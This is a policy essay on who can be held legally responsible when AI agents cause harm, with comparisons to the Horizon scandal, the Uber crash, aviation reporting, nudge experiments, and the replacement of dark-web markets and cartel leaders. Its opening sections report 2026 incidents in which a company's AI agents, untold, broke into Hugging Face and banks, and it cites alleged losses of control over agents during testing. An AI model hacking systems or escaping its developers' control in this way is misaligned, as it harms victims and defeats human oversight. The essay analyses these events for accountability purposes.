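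Federal officials have given no sign that they will test the other view. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. A White House executive order cites the CFAA, but it targets people who use AI to break into computers. None of these statements clearly covers a company whose agent broke in without being told to.

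The states have been more active. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep its evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by AI agents. Reuters' *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* noted that an investigation does not necessarily lead to charges. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company or its staff over the intrusions.

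A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would create two new grounds for liability, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The first would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. The second would apply to developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack but did not install reasonable safeguards. Developers could face criminal as well as civil liability.

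"Had reason to know" is a much lower standard than knowledge, and criminal law rarely uses so low a standard for serious offences. The bill would probably cover a company that repeated July's mistakes. It would not help against a structural loss of control, because AI systems can cause one without hacking anybody. The production web's management software, for example, has its owner's permission for almost everything it does.

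### Holding a company and its managers responsible

Several legal doctrines reduce the need to find one person with a guilty mind. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly to benefit the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court also allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. If one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the rule, the jury could treat the bank as knowing both.

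This doctrine of collective knowledge applies when many hands inside a company cause a harm. At UBS, some analysts understood the danger of CDOs while other employees went on buying them. A court could attribute the analysts' knowledge to the bank, although holding a dangerous investment is not a crime. Courts are cautious about the doctrine. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine pieces of innocent knowledge from different employees to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

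The doctrine of collective knowledge could not cover a harm spread over a whole economy, because it combines knowledge only within a single company. If 100 companies each had one piece of the evidence that people were losing control, no court would combine the pieces and treat every company as knowing the whole. The rule that makes companies answer for their employees is also limited, because it assumes that a human employee committed the crime. That is why Ohm's exercise had to replace the agents with people.

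The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets courts convict a manager without proof of knowledge or intent. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. The trial court had fined him $50 on each of five counts. Punishments in more recent cases have been harsher. Two egg company executives were each sentenced to three months in prison after a 2010 salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

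Congress could write a similar rule for AI safety, which might lead executives to check what their laboratories are doing. But the doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and a few other areas of public welfare, and it requires the company to have broken a specific rule. Managers can also defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation. The head of one AI company can prevent a break-in by its own agents but not an economy-wide shift to automated management, so the doctrine would not reach the shift.

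Since 2016, British financial regulators have gone further by requiring banks to make a senior manager responsible for each important area of their business before anything goes wrong. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. He had not made sure that a supplier was ready before the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers then lost access to their accounts.

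If every AI company had to name such a manager, responsibility would be much less likely to get lost among departments. Legislators could also make somebody in each company responsible for keeping humans in charge of certain decisions. But a manager who took every reasonable step would not be liable, even if the combined effect of all the companies was disastrous. A senior-manager regime could therefore address a harm spread over a whole economy only indirectly, by enforcing a rule that applied to every company.

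### Civil liability

Civil courts can order compensation or a change of conduct without proof of a crime. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and harmed them as a result. Equal carelessness across the industry is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found the owners of two tugboats at fault because their boats had no working radios and sailed into a storm, although most tugs did not carry radios either. OpenAI could not defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that its competitors tested their agents in the same way.

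Negligence is less useful when safety depends on what everyone does. Judge Learned Hand, who also decided the tugboat case, later suggested that a precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that 100 companies could each spend $10 million on human oversight, and that a structural loss of control would cost $1 trillion. If all of them did it, the probability of the loss would fall by ten percentage points. The precautions would cost $1 billion and save an expected $100 billion. But if only one company did it, the probability might fall by one in a million, which saves an expected $1 million. Hand's formula would then excuse each company for not spending the $10 million.

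A court might avoid this result by asking what would happen if everyone took the precaution, but the plaintiffs would face another obstacle, because negligence law mostly protects people from physical injury and property damage. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, businesses sued the gas company for sales they lost when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses. People who gradually lose their influence over an economy might not even have a financial loss, because Critch's story includes cheap goods and generous pensions. Federal courts would probably reject their lawsuits anyway, because those courts do not hear plaintiffs whose only complaint is shared by the whole public.

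Under strict liability, a company that stores explosives must usually pay for the damage from an explosion even if it took every precaution. Nissenbaum recommended a similar rule for software. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged Congress to adopt one for AI developers. Ohm also thought that civil cases could use existing state law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices. Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

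Strict liability has a clear advantage over criminal law for intrusions like those of 2026, because a victim such as Hugging Face would need to show that the company's agents caused the damage, but not what anyone at the company knew. The company would then have a reason to run fewer risky tests and to make each one safer. The rule would be less effective against a catastrophe that cost more than the company could pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes extra damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to such a catastrophe.

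Strict liability would not be enough to address a structural loss of control, because a plaintiff must still connect a recognised injury to a particular defendant. It could affect the process indirectly if many steps toward a loss of control also caused ordinary accidents, for which companies would be liable. But a company would owe nothing if its systems worked smoothly and merely made people less necessary.

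California's AB 316, as described in an opinion article on Common Dreams, stops people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that it caused the harm autonomously. A company can therefore no longer avoid liability by relying on the simplest form of Matthias's gap. It can still argue, among other defences, that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with others. In a lawsuit over an economy-wide harm, it could argue that the harm would have happened without the company's involvement.

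The same article calls for criminal prosecution of AI executives and predicts that one serious case could change the industry's behaviour almost overnight. The prediction may be true of testing practices, which executives can control, but the article offers no evidence from other industries.

Market-share liability does more to ease the problem of proving causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman developed a tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had bought. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug and divided liability by market share. A company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award.

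Market-share liability is the civil doctrine that best fits a harm with many contributors, since plaintiffs don't have to show which company's contribution was decisive. But courts developed it for the drug DES, whose makers sold practically identical pills, and each victim's injury came from an identifiable kind of product. Courts have often refused to extend the rule to products that differ in how dangerous they are. AI systems differ a great deal, and a bank that automates lending contributes to a structural loss of control differently from a company that sells chatbots. Judges would need a way to measure each company's contribution, and none exists. Plaintiffs would also still need an injury that the law recognises.

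When the public as a whole suffers, public nuisance law allows a government to sue as plaintiff over an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean water or safe streets. Ten Californian cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, and three of the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Other courts have resisted this use of the law. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products.

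California sued OpenAI under nuisance and unfair competition law on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims.

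The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could also count violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That reply does not answer the allegation that OpenAI ignored signs of trouble in its own tests, but it does point to a limit of the remedy, since a court order would bind OpenAI and not its competitors. To address a harm spread across a whole economy, a state would have to sue a large share of the companies in it and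 persuade a judge that people have a legal right to remain in control of the economy.

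## What damage does blaming the wrong cause do?

A lawsuit that misses the cause of a harm may fail and change nothing, but blaming the wrong cause can also do new damage. Innocent people may go to prison, and others may stop admitting their mistakes. Voters may lose interest in a larger reform, or one country may retaliate against another for something the other did not do. Most of the evidence comes from post offices, aircraft, hospitals and opinion surveys, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

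### Faulty software and innocent postmasters

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Fujitsu supplied the software. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and their contracts made them liable for losses they caused through carelessness. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually told the subpostmaster to cover it.

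Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, a clerk in the Scottish village of Dalmellington tried to record an £8,000 cash delivery and kept pressing the key when the screen froze. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the accounts included £24,000 the branch had never received. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

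The Post Office could prosecute subpostmasters without going through the police. English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known errors. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed off figures they could not explain and hoped to avoid a theft charge. Many also recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having these problems.

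Even when software errors are rare, most of the suspects they help produce can be innocent. Suppose the Post Office has 12,000 branches, theft causes a shortfall at one in 1,000 of them each year, and its Horizon software falsely reports a shortfall at one in 200. The Post Office would see 12 real shortfalls and 60 false ones, so five out of six suspects would be innocent. If it prosecuted them all and won, it could take the convictions as proof that Horizon reliably identified thieves.

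Courts convicted more than 700 branch managers between 1999 and 2015, and prosecutors wrongly pursued around 1,000 people, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of convictions at around 1,000. Even the higher figure may be incomplete. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported that a government department was still reviewing about 100 benefit fraud prosecutions it had brought with the Post Office's support.

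It took about 25 years to clear most of these people. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office later brought in independent investigators, but dismissed them in 2015 and closed its mediation scheme. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters in court. In December 2019, a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. Courts later quashed the convictions of 111 people. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, a few months after a television drama about the case.

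The government set up the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, in September 2020, and gave it the power to compel witnesses in June 2021. It heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the harm people suffered and their compensation. Williams found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also found that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but kept insisting it was accurate. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, he criticised "egregious delays" in compensation and said there should never have been four separate schemes. By the end of September 2026, claimants had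 received about £1,731 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

The remaining volumes, which will cover what executives knew and when, had not appeared by late 2026. Police were then focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them. Rowe reports that they expected to have files ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028.

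In the Horizon scandal, a particular product was faulty and particular people defended it, some of whom may have committed crimes, so it was not a structural loss of control. But the case shows that an institution can mistake one technical failure for hundreds of separate thefts for years. Something similar could happen to employees who sign off the work of AI systems. Like the subpostmasters, they would be responsible for results they could not check, while another company held the records.

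### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, notes in its summary of her idea that this can happen by accident or by design.

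In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The police said she had been watching a television show on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

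The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot prosecute anyone, voted 3–0 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three failures to an "inadequate safety culture" and also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. The Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

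Some of those decisions concerned the software. It switched several times between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and they had made it wait a second before braking in an emergency, in case the alarm was false. Other decisions concerned the drivers. Uber had recently reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that showed whether drivers were watching the road.

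Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part, because she had real control over the car. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). This death depended a good deal on what Vasquez did, by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. But replacing her might not have prevented the next one, because another driver who sat alone for hours beside software that seldom failed would have been prone to the same inattention.

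The expert-witness site Visual Expert complains that the NTSB blamed Vasquez in its probable-cause finding, despite its own findings about Uber. That seems too harsh on the investigators, who described the company's failings at length. The criminal case is a better example of a moral crumple zone, since it ended with a conviction for the driver and no charge against the company that designed her job.

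Few operators are left to blame in the later stages of Critch's production web. In earlier stages, companies may keep a human approver mainly to satisfy a regulator or an insurer. If that person has thirty seconds to review a decision and competitors' approvers have twenty, punishing the approver for a bad decision would not reduce the pressure to hurry. No accident investigation has established that AI companies use human approvers in this way, but Elish's cases make it a reasonable concern.

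### When people stop reporting mistakes

Structural causes are easier to find when many people describe small failures, but people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. People in American aviation learned this after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew who crashed.

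The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes their names from reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

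Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own errors. A 2001 law gave them confidentiality and immunity, except for serious misconduct. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists. Dutch controllers are said to have filed about half as many reports after prosecutors charged three of them over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport.

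Immunity may not explain the whole increase in reports in Denmark, because the same law made reporting compulsory and introduced fines for failing to report. The increase also doesn't show that accidents fell. More reports give investigators more to work with, but somebody still has to act on what they find.

Evidence from medicine is more mixed. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected the better-led of eight hospital units to record fewer medication errors, but they recorded more. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest, and the difference seemed to reflect how willing nurses were to talk about errors as well as how many they made. A hospital that punished the units with the most recorded errors might have punished the most honest ones. The sample was small, though, and Edmondson could not count errors that everyone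 had missed.

Fear is also only one reason hospital staff don't report harm. In 2012, inspectors at the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the events that harmed older patients on the public insurance programme. For 61% of the events, staff hadn't thought there was anything to report. Protecting staff from punishment would not help much in those cases, but clearer rules about what counts as an incident might.

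The most disputed recent case is that of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee who gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative in 2017. The patient died. Vaught reported the mistake at once, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Nursing organisations warned that the conviction would discourage others from reporting errors. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the errors that people hide.

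AI companies face a similar choice about what to record. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's alleged admissions that it lost control of agents during tests. Other companies may respond by looking for such incidents less carefully or describing them more vaguely. This inference from aviation has a weakness, since a company that decides to run a dangerous test is not much like an air traffic controller who makes a mistake. A law could protect an engineer who reports an incident without protecting an employer that ignored earlier ones.

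### Small remedies and support for large ones

A conviction may also persuade people that the authorities have dealt with the problem. The closest experimental evidence comes from climate policy. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein studied whether a cheap measure reduces support for an expensive one that would achieve more. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they write that the economist Richard Thaler pointed out in 2017 that the only source for this worry seemed to be a newspaper opinion piece.

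Six experiments published in 2019, with about 4,400 participants, covered an expensive measure and a cheap one. The expensive measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The cheap one was a nudge, which steers people's choices without removing any options. Electricity companies would enrol customers in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Some participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone answered questions about both policies, but the order varied.

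| Participants and set-up | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support for the tax with a nudge on offer, or after a question about one | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, first experiment | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Online, repeat of the first | 72% | 63% | No |
| Online, with the tax's cost to households stressed | 46% | 38% | No |
| Online, same stress on cost, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% | Yes |
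| Online, same stress on cost, pension nudge | 44% | 44% | No |
| Online, nudge first | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Graduates of a public policy school, nudge first | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Online, nudge first, final experiment | 70% | 60% | No |
| Online, nudge first, with its small effect explained | 70% | 72% | No |

The pension nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so participants were not merely reluctant to approve two policies at once. Answering the question about the tax first did not reduce support for the green energy nudge either. The researchers think a nudge gives people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they explained how little the green energy nudge would achieve, support for the tax recovered and the nudge remained just as popular.

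The choices were hypothetical, and the online participants earned 50 cents for a five-minute survey. About half of the policy graduates had influenced public policy at work, so the result is harder to dismiss as the reaction of uninformed people. Still, answering a survey is very different from voting in a legislature.

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the psychologist Nick Chater and Loewenstein distinguish policies that try to change individuals within a system (the i-frame) from policies that change the system itself (the s-frame). They had long supported the individual approach, but now thought it was a mistake. Its results had been modest. In a separate comparison, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that trials by two American nudge units raised the target behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in published academic studies. Chater and Loewenstein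 also argue that companies encourage the individual view because it diverts attention from regulation. Their examples include the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

The journal published 33 commentaries on *The i-frame and the s-frame*. Some critics thought the contrast between the two frames was too sharp. Automatic enrolment in a pension, for example, is a nudge for the employee but a legal duty for every employer. Others blamed the lack of large reforms on lobbying and the cost to voters rather than on behavioural scientists. The second objection is strong, because industries were fighting carbon taxes long before anyone proposed a green energy nudge. The 2019 experiments show that a small remedy can affect opinion, but they don't show that one has ever stopped a law.

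All of these studies concern policy nudges, not prosecutions. Like a nudge, a prosecution costs most voters very little. But a trial can also reveal internal emails and testimony that make people angrier about the system. The television drama about Horizon told the story through individual victims and officials, and within months public pressure led Parliament to pass a law quashing convictions. The law gave the victims justice, but it did not change the presumption that computers work properly, which was one of the causes.

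It is a reasonable guess that pursuing AI culprits weakens support for structural reform, but no one has tested this directly. To test it, researchers could tell half of a sample that a court had convicted an AI executive after a serious incident, tell the other half that the investigation was still open, and ask everyone whether they support a rule limiting what all companies may automate.

### False accusations between states

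Governments can go to war over a false accusation. In February 1898, the American warship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, in Spanish-ruled Cuba, killing more than 260 sailors. A naval court blamed a mine without saying who had laid it, and much of the American press accused Spain. By April, the United States and Spain were at war. In 1976, a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the most likely cause was a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition, though historians still disagree.

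On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day, and Congress authorised further force within a week. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that no attack had taken place. Nervous crews had misread their radar and sonar, and intelligence officers had misinterpreted intercepted messages.

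The mistakes alone probably did not cause either war. The United States and Spain were already in conflict over Cuba, and North Vietnamese boats really had attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier. But the false reports helped determine when the fighting began and made it easier for leaders to win support.

Attacks on computer networks can create the same confusion. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. Investigators traced the attack to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. The United States did not retaliate, partly because investigators had a few weeks to identify the intruders. People may also be more cautious about responding to cyberattacks. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider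 found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects.

None of these incidents had a structural cause, so they cannot show how a government would respond to one. The danger with AI is that a structural failure across the economy would have no individual culprit for investigators to trace. If automated trading and delivery systems in one country broke down together during a dispute with a rival that also had advanced AI, sabotage would be a natural suspicion, and ruling it out might take a long time. After the flash crash, American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

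## How quickly were removed drug bosses, illegal markets and pirate sites replaced?

How much removing a culprit achieves depends partly on how quickly others take over the role. The following model illustrates this and does not come from any of the studies below.

Suppose that a participant carries out a share s of some activity before the authorities remove it. Others can eventually take over a fraction σ of what it did, which is its substitutability, and the gap they have yet to fill halves every h months. Over the first T months, the average loss of activity is

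(s/T) × [(1 − σ)T + σ(h/ln 2)(1 − 2^(−T/h))]

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. The term (1 − σ)T covers activity that nobody replaces, and the rest covers the temporary shortfall before others take over. The table shows the loss if the removed participant had 25% of the activity.

| Fraction others can take over (σ) | Time for the gap to halve (h) | Period (T) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 month | 1 year | 5% |
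| 90% | 6 months | 1 year | 15% |
| 90% | 6 months | 5 years | 6% |
| 10% | 1 month | 1 year | 23% |

A removal can achieve a lot over one year simply because replacement is slow, but over five years the result depends mostly on σ. The model assumes that the removal doesn't scare the remaining participants into changing their behaviour, and that they do no more harm than the one they replace. Some of the cases below don't meet these assumptions.

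### Dark-web markets

Dark-web markets are websites that hide their location and let people trade drugs and other illegal goods, usually for the digital currency Bitcoin. Silk Road, the first modern one, opened in 2011, and the FBI closed it in October 2013. Every Bitcoin payment appears in a public record, so researchers can trace payments after a market closes.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 31 markets, 24 of which closed between 2013 and 2019. Police raided nine of the 24, the owners of 12 ran off with their customers' money, and three closed voluntarily. After a closure, total trade on all the markets recovered in nine days on average, and half the time within three. Five days after a closure, 85% of the users who would normally have come back were trading somewhere else. The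 users who moved had typically traded about ten times as much as those who did not, which helps explain how trade could recover even though many people left.

If a market with a quarter of all trade closes, others can take over all its business, and the shortfall halves every three days, the closure reduces that year's trade by only about 0.3%. The real figure may be higher, because ElBahrawy and colleagues dated each recovery with a stock-trading method that detects when trade turned upwards, not whether it reached the level it would have reached without the closure.

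A study of one police operation found a slower recovery. In November 2014, agencies from the United States and 16 European countries closed several markets and arrested 17 people in Operation Onymous. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) followed five of the largest markets, three of which police had closed, for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. It estimated sales from the number of reviews that buyers left. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had left open, so the operation seems to have frightened people who were not its targets. Sales then rebounded to about twice their earlier level.

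Few of the old dealers seem to have taken part in this recovery. Only 6% of those who had sold exclusively on the closed markets appeared on the two surviving markets within four weeks, and 8% within 12 weeks. The Bitcoin study's much higher figure, 85% of returning users moving within days, covered buyers as well as dealers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also recognised dealers by their names, which dealers could easily change. Customers still got their drugs, whether from new dealers or from old ones under new names.

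Prices support this reading. In a standard theory of drug enforcement, the risk of arrest acts like a tax that dealers pass on to their customers. If Operation Onymous had made drugs scarce or selling much riskier, the remaining dealers should have charged more, but prices hardly changed. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni warn that their data were patchy because the software that copied the markets' pages often missed some. The researchers also could not see dealers who went back to selling in person.

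A fraud by a few administrators removed more sellers from online drug markets than Operation Onymous, a police operation across 17 countries. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015. The number of sellers dropped by 627 after Operation Onymous and by 910 after the closure of Evolution, then the largest market, whose owners had disappeared with their customers' money. Neither event significantly changed how fast the number of sellers grew afterwards.

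When dark-web markets closed, an average of 66% of the users who moved went to the same market, usually one that was already large or had many of the same users. Police took advantage of this in July 2017, when the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, after Dutch officers had secretly taken control of Hansa, the second-largest. The Dutch officers watched AlphaBay's customers arrive and then closed Hansa too, 16 days after AlphaBay according to Chua (2021). The tactic gave police information about buyers and sellers and gave users a reason to distrust the next market they tried. Even so, the total volume of dark-web trade did not begin to decline until late 2018.

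Almost 12 years after the end of Silk Road, European police closed a market called Archetyp, which had more than half a million users and over 17,000 listings, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*. Markets had responded to the early police operations by adding stronger login checks, and users had responded by encrypting more of their messages.

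### Pirate film sites

In June 2011, authorities shut down kino.to, a major German site for streaming pirated films. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compares the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries before and after the shutdown. It subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Germany. For example, if visits to pirate sites had fallen by 40% in Germany and 10% elsewhere, it would have attributed about 30 percentage points of the German fall to the shutdown.

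The shutdown of kino.to did little to reduce piracy, mainly because people quickly switched to other pirate sites. An earlier version, *Online copyright enforcement, consumer behavior, and market structure*, estimated that piracy fell by about 30% over four weeks, while the use of licensed film sites rose by only 2.5%. New pirate sites appeared rapidly. Kino.to had dominated the German market, but several sites now shared its audience, so the authorities would have had to close more of them to have the same effect again. News coverage may have increased piracy, since people who had never visited kino.to but clicked on articles about its closure went to pirate sites more often afterwards.

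British courts provided a better test of whether blocking many sites at once helps. They ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 other sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had not in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020). After the 2012 block, users of The Pirate Bay moved to other pirate sites or evaded the block, and did not use legal services more. After the 2014 blocks, users of the blocked sites pirated less and increased their use of paid subscription sites by 7–12%. The results for 2013 were similar.

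These results suggest that how easily a site can be replaced depends on which alternatives are available. Other sites could take over The Pirate Bay's audience because they were still accessible, but the later orders blocked many of the obvious replacements together. It may also have mattered that British viewers could already subscribe to Netflix, which did not reach Germany until 2014. *The Decline of Online Piracy* (Quintais and Poort, 2019) attributes the decline to the market rather than to enforcement. The British experiments fit a compromise in which enforcement works better when people have legal alternatives.

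### Cartel leaders

When police remove a drug boss, the smuggling routes remain as valuable as before, and several people may want to take over. Between December 2006 and 2010, Mexican forces captured or killed 18 cartel leaders and 119 of their lieutenants. Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, describe four ways this could lead to more killings:

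- Members of the cartel fight over who will lead it.
- Rival cartels attack while it is weak.
- Local gangs that the leader had kept under control turn to kidnapping and extortion.
- The cartel retaliates against the government.

The researchers had too little data to test the last of these. The others were also difficult to measure, because captures might happen where cartels were already fighting. Violence that had prompted a capture could then look like its result. The researchers therefore compared each municipality where a capture took place with a weighted combination of other municipalities, giving the most weight to those whose homicide rates had followed a similar path before the capture.

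In the six months after a leader's removal, killings of men aged 15–39 were 36.5% higher than in the comparison group. The researchers used these killings as a proxy for fights between cartels because the numbers closely tracked the government's count of drug-related murders. Homicides in the rest of the population rose by 34%. After six months, the researchers could no longer detect a clear difference in the municipality where the leader was removed. In neighbouring municipalities, however, homicides in the rest of the population were about 30% higher between the seventh and twelfth months.

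Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect on violence in the municipality where it happened. Cartels may have replaced lieutenants more smoothly than leaders, since a leader still in charge can appoint a successor. But government figures showed more drug-related deaths in neighbouring municipalities with a port, airport, rail crossing or border crossing, where control of the route was worth fighting over.

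The main estimates for leaders rest on only 13 municipalities, so one unusual place could strongly affect them. The calculations seem sound. FORRT's *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a team reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced 13 of 15 claims. The two failures were minor, and one appears to involve two swapped digits in a sample size.

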